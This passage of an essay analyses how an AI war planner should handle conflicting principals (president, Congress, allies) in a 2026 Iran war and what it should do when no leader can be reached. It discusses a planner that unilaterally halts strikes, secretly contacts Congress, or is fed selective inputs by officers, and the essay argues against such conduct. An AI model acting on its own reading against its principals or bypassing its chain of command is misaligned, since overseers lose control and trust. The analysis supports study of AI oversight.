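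Lawyers disagree about whether the June resolution bound the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't make legally binding decisions without sending them to the president. Scott Anderson, an editor at the legal site Lawfare, says the concurrent-resolution clause is therefore generally thought unconstitutional. The campaign group Demand Progress replies that Congress wrote the clause specifically to bind presidents in unauthorized wars. The courts may never decide. Judges have usually treated such disputes as political questions, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*.

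The House passed another resolution in July and a third on 15 September, by 220 to 204. The Senate rejected the September measure by 48 to 51 on 19 November, according to Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. Congress had then neither authorized the war nor forbidden it in a way the administration accepted.

A planner would have trouble inferring an aim from these votes. Representative Josh Gottheimer voted for the March resolution while saying America must "crush Iran". He wanted to make the administration state its goals (JNS, *House rejects Iran war powers resolution*). Senator Bill Cassidy changed his vote in June after the White House gave him a private briefing (Jalonick, 2026, *House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*). Senator Thom Tillis backed a resolution in September and opposed the next one in November. He told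 CBS that the resolution was only a statement from Congress and he had already made it (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

The resolutions directed the president to stop fighting but did not specify what settlement he should seek. On this record, Congress is better described as a principal for whether a war may continue and how much it may cost than for what the war should achieve. Its funding bills are a more effective tool than these resolutions, since both generals and software have to plan around a budget limit. Senate Democrats, who will hold the majority from January, are considering using those bills to stop the war.

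### Allies with different wars

On 18 March Israel bombed South Pars, the world's largest natural gas field, which Iran shares with Qatar. Iran retaliated by attacking Qatar's main gas plant. Trump said the United States had known nothing about the Israeli attack, but several officials told reporters that Israel had informed Washington in advance. In the Washington Post's *Deepening Iran conflict exposes cracks in U.S. and Israeli objectives*, a senior American official says Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, wanted to wreck Iran's economy and Trump wanted to keep it intact.

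The two air forces were also hitting different things. About 40 percent of Israel's estimated 8,000 strikes had targeted the forces Iran would use to put down an uprising, according to a Middle East security official, while the Americans mostly attacked military targets. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told a House committee that the two governments' objectives differed. Israeli officials denied it and described a division of labour. Netanyahu agreed to hold off on further attacks on the gas field. The Straits Times' *US, Israel tactics diverge on Iran as Trump’s goals still ‘fuzzy’* reports that he called Trump "the leader" and himself the ally. By June the two men openly wanted different things, according to Associated Press' *Netanyahu and Trump are at odds over the war they started together* (2026).

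The Israeli officials were probably right about much of the campaign. Destroying missiles served both governments, so they could divide the targets without agreeing on what the war was for. But the strike on South Pars served Israel's aim at the expense of America's. An AI planner working for both governments could have run for weeks without meeting such a target, and nobody could have learned from its record how it would handle one.

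NATO had a formal way of handling such targets when it bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999. Its nineteen governments had to agree, so they approved the campaign in stages, and the larger allies reviewed sensitive targets individually. France held back strikes on Belgrade's bridges, and President Jacques Chirac later claimed credit for saving them. General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, told senators afterwards that he would have hit Belgrade hard on the first night. He may have been right that this would have shortened the war, but the campaign might have failed if France or Greece had abandoned it in the first week. The Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, gave in after failing to split the alliance.

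Short's commander, General Wesley Clark, led both NATO's forces and the American forces in Europe, so he answered to the alliance and to the Pentagon. In June, Russian troops unexpectedly took the airport at Pristina, the capital of Kosovo. Clark wanted to block the runways, but his British subordinate, General Mike Jackson, refused, saying he wasn't going to start a third world war. Both men called their governments. The British government backed Jackson, the American government did not insist, and the runways stayed open. Clark was formally Jackson's only superior, but Jackson turned to his own government when the order became dangerous.

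Governments routinely restricted what their troops could do for NATO in Afghanistan. David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman describe these restrictions, known as caveats, in *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014). Germany kept most of its soldiers in the relatively quiet north, and other governments barred theirs from offensive operations. National officers could also refuse a NATO order by playing a "red card". Auerswald and Saideman found that multiparty governments tended to impose the tightest restrictions, probably because the most reluctant party had to agree, so divisions within a government carried over into the alliance.

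Written caveats are easy for planning software, which can store them as limits and never send a German company south. Unwritten limits are harder, because a commander discovers them only when a contingent's colonel calls his capital. Huang and colleagues found that AI agents seldom ask about missing restrictions. A NATO planner would need to ask each contingent about its limits beforehand, and should still expect to miss a few.

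### One government, several lists

Officials in one government can also give a planner conflicting aims. In his formal letter to Congress about the first strikes, Trump listed the free flow of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz as one of his aims (The Statesman, 2026), but Hegseth's public list at the time omitted it. Although Trump had urged Iranians to overthrow their government, his CIA director, John Ratcliffe, later told a House committee that Trump's goals "did not include regime change" (The Week's *Why do the US and Israel seem to be fighting two different*).

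In law this conflict is simpler than the one with Congress, because American cabinet members have no war aims of their own. They speak for the president, and if they get him wrong, he can correct them. Herb, Cohen and colleagues, in *Trump’s Iran war message marked by exaggerated threats and shifting, contradictory goals*, quote Hegseth telling reporters that Trump would communicate exactly what he wanted and "we will follow those orders". A planner in Hegseth's department would still receive Hegseth's list and would have to notice that the president's letter also mentioned shipping. In a country where the cabinet decides collectively, the planner can't settle the matter by asking one person, because the prime minister may not have the authority to answer for the others.

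### Playing one principal against another

Deborah Avant, an American political scientist, studied how divided authority affects armies in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994). A British officer who dislikes the cabinet's orders can't appeal to anyone else, since the cabinet normally controls Parliament. An American officer answers to Congress as well as the president, and Congress pays for the army and confirms its generals. President Kennedy wanted the US Army to learn to fight guerrillas, but it largely went on preparing for a conventional war and fought that way in Vietnam. In Avant's account it could do so because Congress had paid for a conventional army, and a president can't easily punish generals whom Congress supports. The British army, which answered to a single civilian authority, adapted faster in Malaya.

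The two wars also differed in that Britain ran Malaya as a colony, with its own police and administration, which made adapting easier. But Avant's mechanism is plausible. It adds to Feaver's model of a single principal watching an agent, because another principal can be a source of information and a protector. She used the same idea to explain why American generals could resist small interventions in the 1990s. When civilians disagree, officers can take the cautious side without much risk.

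Protection has limits. The Pentagon suspected Clark of bypassing it to win allied and White House support for a ground invasion of Kosovo, and it ended his command early.

Planning software has less reason than a general to do this, but the people who run it may have plenty. Suppose a headquarters uses a planner that handles uncertainty about whose aims count by giving each principal a weight. An officer who opposes the war can give it speeches by members of Congress who want to end the war, while an officer who supports the war can give it the president's. Either can then present the result as a neutral estimate of what the country wants.

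### Why averaging fails

An obvious remedy is to combine everybody's aims into one. Suppose three allied governments are fighting a coastal state that has a nuclear programme and has closed a strait. They rank their possible aims like this:

| | Most wanted | Next | Least wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | Nuclear disarmament | Regime change | Open shipping |
| Partner 2 | Regime change | Open shipping | Nuclear disarmament |
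| Partner 3 | Open shipping | Nuclear disarmament | Regime change |

Partners 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to regime change. Partners 1 and 2 prefer regime change to open shipping. Partners 2 and 3 prefer open shipping to disarmament. Each aim therefore loses to another by two to one, and the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each partner's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

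A planner that asked the partners to vote on two aims at a time could choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the partners first compare disarmament with regime change, disarmament wins and then loses to open shipping. If they first compare regime change with open shipping, regime change wins and then loses to disarmament. The aim the planner introduces last always wins. Whatever the planner recommends, it can truthfully report that two of the three partners preferred it to some alternative.

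Averaging the ranks doesn't help, because each aim comes first once, second once and third once, so all three tie. If the partners drop regime change from the list, open shipping beats disarmament two to one, even though no partner has changed how they rank those two. Whoever writes the list can therefore affect the choice between two aims by adding or removing a third, much as a staff officer can by padding a list of options.

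Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no cleverer rule escapes this entirely. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. Then it can't meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
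- No single member's ranking always decides the group's.

Voting on pairs of options can give an inconsistent ranking, and averaging ranks violates Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. A chain of command with one person at the top gives a consistent ranking because it gives up Arrow's condition that no one person's ranking may dictate the group's. That person is a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, even if voters elected her.

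Cycles can't arise if the options lie on one scale and every partner likes an option less the further it is from that partner's favourite. Partners who disagree only about how many ships to send can settle on the middle position. Preferences about war often don't fit this pattern. A government that believes in either winning or staying out, as Weinberger did, prefers both a large force and no force to a small one.

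Numbers carry more information than ranks, so the planner might ask each partner to score the aims from 0 to 100 and add up the scores. The following scores are invented but fit the rankings above. Partner 1 gives disarmament 100, regime change 60 and shipping 0. Partner 2 gives regime change 100, shipping 50 and disarmament 0. Partner 3 gives shipping 100, disarmament 70 and regime change 0. Disarmament wins, but Partner 2 likes it least and can do better by exaggerating:

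| What the partners report | Disarmament | Regime change | Open shipping | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | 170 | 160 | 150 | Disarmament |
| Partner 2 raises shipping from 50 to 90 | 170 | 160 | 190 | Open shipping |
| Partner 1 raises regime change from 60 to 95 | 170 | 195 | 190 | Regime change |
| Partner 3 raises disarmament from 70 to 100 | 200 | 195 | 190 | Disarmament |

Each change improves the result for the partner that makes it. By the end, the original winner is back, but the planner no longer knows how strongly any partner feels. Even honest scores might not be comparable. One partner may give a score of 100 because its cities are within missile range, and another because its fuel prices are too high.

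Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a machine that serves several people, each with a private goal, by maximizing a combination of their payoffs, such as the sum. Because each person wants her own result rather than the combined one, people gain by exaggerating their likes and dislikes. A theorem of the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that a method of choosing that nobody can manipulate must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of those kinds. Fickinger and colleagues also showed that, when the machine learns from people's behaviour in one common way, a computer can quickly find the most advantageous way to mislead it.

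Their remedy is for the machine to learn from choices whose consequences people have to live with, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate. In one example, three people vote on three options, and lying is worthwhile under a third of the possible preferences. That share falls to a ninth when a person's own choice affects her as much as the group's result does.

For a coalition, this suggests watching what partners commit as well as what they say. A government that calls regime change vital but won't risk its own aircraft for it probably cares less than it claims. Israel's choice of targets was better evidence of its aims than its officials' denials. But this evidence is reliable only if the partner bears the consequences of its actions, and Qatar suffered most of the retaliation for the attack on South Pars. An ally that can act alone can also force the others to act. Rubio explained the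 American attack partly by saying that Israel was going to strike anyway and that Iran would then retaliate against American forces.

Developers already combine many people's judgments when they train language models. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when people disagree for reasons the model can't see, the standard method amounts to adding up the ranks each person would give the possible answers. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), argue that developers should choose such a rule deliberately, deciding whose judgments to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. A planner trained on the reactions of officers from five armies will contain such a rule even if nobody chose it, and the five governments should know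 what it is.

### Obey, overlap or report

A planner can obey the legal chain of command, which gives it one consistent answer and keeps somebody responsible for the result. But the chain may be part of the dispute. An American planner that kept helping with strikes after the June resolution would in effect have accepted the president's reading of the Constitution. It still seems worse to me for any government to build software that would stop the strikes on its own reading, because the software would be deciding a question that judges have avoided for decades. In a coalition there may be no common chain to obey, as Clark found at Pristina.

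The planner could instead act only on aims that all its principals share. For the United States and Israel, that would have allowed attacks on missile factories and ruled out South Pars. But the most reluctant partner then sets the limit, as France did over the bridges. Sometimes the partners share nothing the planner can act on, as in the voting cycle, where the three partners don't all agree on the order of any two aims. A shared task may also serve an aim that only one partner has, since destroying an army's missiles makes its government easier to overthrow.

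The planner can also report the conflict and wait for the principals to settle it. That respects everyone's authority, but waiting still favors one side. If the bombing continues in the meantime, the president gets his way, and if it stops, Congress does. The principals may also not want the planner to ask. Allies often stay together by leaving their differences vague, and a leaked memo listing each government's real aim could harm the coalition.

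These rules suit different parts of the job. When the planner drafts, it should look for plans that serve the shared aims, because a draft doesn't require anyone to give anything up. When forces are about to act, it should follow the lawful chain of command of the country they belong to, including that country's caveats. It should always report any conflict of aims to the people in that chain, and it should wait for their answer if the action can't be undone and would damage a partner's aim. Waiting would have delayed a strike on South Pars until the two leaders had talked, but it would not have delayed any mine clearing.

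If an AI planner reports conflicts between its principals only to the chain of command, it leaves out Congress, which may be the principal with the grievance. The planner shouldn't message Congress behind the president's back, because it would then be one more agent playing its principals against each other. But Congress can require by law that the planner's records of these conflicts go to congressional oversight committees, as it already requires reports on hostilities.

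Allies can also settle the rule before a war starts, when none of them yet knows which aim the rule will favour. The three partners might agree that each government decides alone what its own aircraft attack, that any of them can veto a strike likely to bring retaliation on its territory, and that all three must approve any attempt to overthrow the coastal government. Partner 2 would dislike the last condition, but it would be better to argue about it before the bombing starts.

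## What should a planner do when no leader can be reached?

The strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026 also killed the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, who control Iran's ballistic missiles. The next day Iranian drones hit the Omani port of Duqm, where one struck foreign workers' housing and injured a man, according to The Jerusalem Post. Oman had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. Mishra's *‘Not our choice’* reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera the attack was "not our choice". He said Iran's military units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance.

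An AI war planner could end up in the same position. It can't ask the leader anything if she is dead or the lines to her bunker are down.

### Iran's general instructions

Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders for about twenty years, under a doctrine called "mosaic defence" that dates from the years after the American invasion of Iraq. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* explains that each of the 31 provinces has its own Guards headquarters and chain of command, so that it can keep fighting when it loses contact with the capital. Reuters reported that the Guards had passed authority far down the ranks before the attack. A deputy defence minister said commanders had also named successors three ranks deep.

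The scope of the instructions is less clear, because Iran hasn't published them. Just Security asserts that every provincial command had authority to launch missiles. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes mosaic defence as a plan for ground forces to fight an invasion as guerrillas, which is very different from firing at Dubai.

Iranian officials said the units were making their own decisions. According to Tag (2026, *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand*), President Masoud Pezeshkian said the forces had been operating under a kind of "fire at will" authority after losing their commanders. He and Araghchi were addressing governments whose territory Iran had just hit, so they had a motive to blame isolated units.

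Outside analysts disagreed about how well Iran's central command still worked. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the size of the barrages implied it was still working. In *The War in Iran* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War judged in mid-March that the Guards "almost certainly" couldn't run a central operation that saved certain missiles for later. That claim is narrower than saying nobody was in charge, and it rests partly on Tehran's own statements about firing at will. The Guards had probably delegated a good deal of authority, but outsiders couldn't tell how much.

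### Whom to strike and when to stop

Araghchi said the leadership had told the forces to be careful about their targets. A missile crew couldn't tell from that instruction whether an American base in Bahrain counted as American or Bahraini. On 7 March Pezeshkian, one of three men temporarily doing the supreme leader's job, apologized to Iran's neighbours and said the forces should stop attacking them unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. Missiles and drones kept flying towards the Gulf states that day, according to KIOS's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026).

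This apparent disobedience may have been a disagreement about what the order meant. The joint wartime headquarters, Khatam al-Anbiya, replied that the forces respected their neighbours' sovereignty and had not attacked them, and that American and Israeli bases across the region remained targets. *Iran dịu giọng với láng giềng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, quotes that reply and also Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who attributed the mixed messages to the absence of a supreme leader with the last word.

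The first week of the war casts doubt on Araghchi's claim, reported in The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*, that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when – and how – war will end". Isolated units can keep fighting without permission, but a ceasefire needs someone they will all obey. Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father by 9 March. In June the Guards fired at Israeli air bases on a Sunday and a Monday, and Khatam al-Anbiya announced a halt that Monday, according to Xinhua's *Iran has abandoned neither battlefield nor negotiating table* (2026).

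On 10 August Mojtaba Khamenei ordered the armed forces to finish merging Khatam al-Anbiya with the General Staff, which sets military policy and prepares the forces for war. Iran International's *Mojtaba Khamenei orders integration of Iran’s top military command bodies* (2026) notes that this partly reversed a separation his father had made in 2016. Iran's rulers may have found the wartime arrangement too loose, though that reason isn't in the reported decree. A single headquarters can settle disputes about targets more easily but is also easier for an enemy to destroy.

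Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, think Iran's doctrine absorbed the opening strikes as its designers intended, and they compare it to mission command. Iran's forces did survive, but mission command assumes that a superior will eventually be reachable again. In early March, the units were following instructions from men who had died.

### Older answers

Nuclear powers have worried about this problem since the 1950s. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they couldn't get a decision in time from him or his lawful stand-in. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who faced a Russian attack and couldn't reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

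Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show how such instructions can go out of date. By 1968, US instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack, even if only one had attacked. The two countries had been hostile to each other for years. Lyndon Johnson changed the instructions that October.

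A British prime minister writes by hand to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. The commander opens the letter only if an attack has destroyed the government and killed the prime minister and her chosen deputy. It may reportedly tell him to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgment or put himself under an ally's command. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of his first checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

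David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the General Staff had failed, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

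Legal succession replaces the missing leader, usually from a list set in advance by law. The process can still be confusing. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House and misstated the constitutional order of succession.

| Arrangement | Who holds authority | What they may do | What limits its age |
|---|---|---|---|
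| Eisenhower's instructions | Senior commanders | Use nuclear weapons in listed emergencies | Nothing, until a president revises them |
| Letters of last resort | A submarine commander | What the letter says | The prime minister's term |
| Perimeter | Duty officers in a bunker | Launch the surviving missiles | Leaders switch it on for a crisis |
| Legal succession | The next official in line | Anything the leader could do | The successor decides afresh |
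| Iran's general instructions | Unit commanders, of unclear rank | Fire at broad classes of target | No known limit |

Only a lawful successor can change the aim or make peace. Anyone else can at most decide for themselves whether to carry out something an earlier leader intended.

### An estimate that stops improving

Once the leader goes silent, the planner learns nothing more from her about her aim, but events continue that might have changed her mind.

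Suppose the planner was 95 percent sure, when her last message arrived, that she wanted to force the coastal state's missiles off the cliffs and not to protect the peace talks. Suppose also that on each silent day there is a 5 percent chance that events would have switched her from one aim to the other. After *t* days the planner's confidence should be

*p* = 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.9ᵗ,

which falls towards even odds. With the same invented values as before (50 and −60 for the strike, 20 and 30 for the escorts), the two plans are worth on average:

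| Days of silence | Confidence in her last known aim | Strike | Escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 44.5 | 20.5 |
| 7 | 72% | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| 21 | 55% | 0.4 | 24.5 |

The escorts become the better choice on the sixth day, even though nothing suggests that the leader has changed her mind. The strike loses so much value because nobody can take it back. If somebody could halt it after the first wave, so that a mistake lost only 10, it would still be worth about 23 after three weeks. But the leader, who cannot be reached, is the person most likely to notice such a mistake.

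The 5 percent daily figure is a guess, and it would be far too low in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The planner might also learn something from how it lost contact with the leader. If the coastal state killed her, she might have wanted her forces to hit back harder, or to avoid a bigger war above all else, but a planner that had never discussed this with her couldn't tell which.

The model also leaves out a change of principal. If the leader has died, the planner no longer works for her. Her last known aim is then evidence of what her government had decided, but her successor may choose a different one.

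### Four defaults in the strait

Suppose that on the tenth day of the campaign a missile hits the capital and the regional headquarters loses all contact with the government. The headquarters uses a planner that also passes orders to ships and aircraft. Eight tankers and their escorts are halfway through the strait. The leader has approved a strike on the cliffs for the following night. The headquarters doesn't know that she decided that morning to postpone it so that her ambassador could talk. The coastal state has just offered by radio to stop firing if the escorts keep away from its shore.

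| Default | The convoy | The strike | The offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Gets through | Goes ahead and wrecks the talks | Gets no answer |
| Hold | Stops among the mines | Doesn't happen | Gets no answer |
| Scale down | Gets through, and no new convoy starts | Waits | Gets no answer yet |
| Seek the lawful successor | Depends on orders for the meantime | Successor decides | Successor can accept |

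Carrying on makes sense for work that is already under way and that either aim would require, such as getting the convoy out. It is dangerous for the strike, because the approval is out of date and nobody at headquarters knows. Approvals for irreversible acts should therefore expire, as conditional answers should. They should lapse after a set number of hours without contact, unless the leader has said otherwise.

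A halt in the middle of a minefield may kill the tankers' crews, so holding is not always the cautious choice. Engineers often make machines safe by having them stop, which works for a factory robot but not for a fleet under fire. If the planner also stopped defending the ships, the coastal state could win by cutting a communications cable.

A planner that scales down an operation still lets the ships defend themselves and finishes any task that would be more dangerous to abandon, but it starts nothing irreversible. Someone has to work out beforehand what that means for each operation. Scaling down also becomes a worse option over time, because the coastal state can lay new mines while the escorts wait in port. A government could reasonably accept it for days, but probably not for months.

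Only a successor can accept the coastal state's offer, but finding one may take hours, and the headquarters needs orders in the meantime. The best default is therefore to scale down operations while looking for the successor. During the search, a named officer whom the government can hold responsible should have authority, and the planner should advise him as before. Britain and the Soviet Union both left the final decision to people, even in the event of a nuclear attack.

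### Rewarding the killers

If an enemy knows that a leader's forces will scale down if she is killed, it has a stronger reason to kill her. This is a serious objection, and deterrence theorists would say a government should promise the opposite.

The promise to fight on may not deter much in a war like this one. Iran's plan to fight on without its leaders had been known for years, and the United States and Israel killed them anyway. Fighting on also hurts people who had no part in the killing, as the Gulf states found in March. A quick succession removes much of what the enemy gains by killing a leader, because after a few days' pause the enemy faces a new leader with the same forces. The government can also keep its default secret, as Britain does with the letters, so that an enemy can't count on restraint. The argument for a standing threat to retaliate is much stronger for a nuclear attack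 on the country itself.

### Old orders and false ones

A force that keeps fighting when it can't reach its leaders may continue after its war is over. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, fought on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, more than 28 years after Japan surrendered, and he and his companions reportedly killed about thirty people there. He had seen leaflets announcing the surrender and took them for enemy tricks. He gave up only when his former commander travelled to the island and read him an order to stop.

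Onoda's suspicion was a reasonable precaution against forgery, but it made him hard to recall. A planner that is easy to recall has the opposite weakness, because an enemy may be able to imitate its leader. Codes help, but they prove only that the sender has the key, not that the leader is alive, free and entitled to give the order. In August 1991 plotters in Moscow cut Mikhail Gorbachev's telephone lines at his holiday house in Crimea, and his vice president, Gennady Yanayev, announced that he was taking over because Gorbachev was ill. Yanayev really was next in line, so a planner looking for the lawful successor would have found him.

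Iran has had a version of this problem since March. Mojtaba Khamenei hasn't appeared in public, and his orders arrive as written messages. In one, he let the June memorandum with Washington go ahead but wrote that "in principle" he had held a different view. Iran International reports that a senior Guards official denied this meant Khamenei opposed negotiations, while one of Khamenei's military advisers said it meant Khamenei's own path had been better. Press TV's *Leader ordered Iran's officials to end state of 'neither war nor peace'* (2026) reports that in November Pezeshkian relayed an order from him to end that state. On its own, that order could mean either a treaty or an offensive. Even if a planner verified that every message was genuine, they would still depend on other people to explain what the messages meant.

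The government should therefore decide beforehand who may speak for it and how they prove their authority. At least two people should confirm any order to begin something irreversible. An order to stop should need less proof, because forces can usually resume an operation they stopped by mistake. But a stop order shouldn't switch off the ships' defences, or an enemy with one stolen code could sink the convoy.
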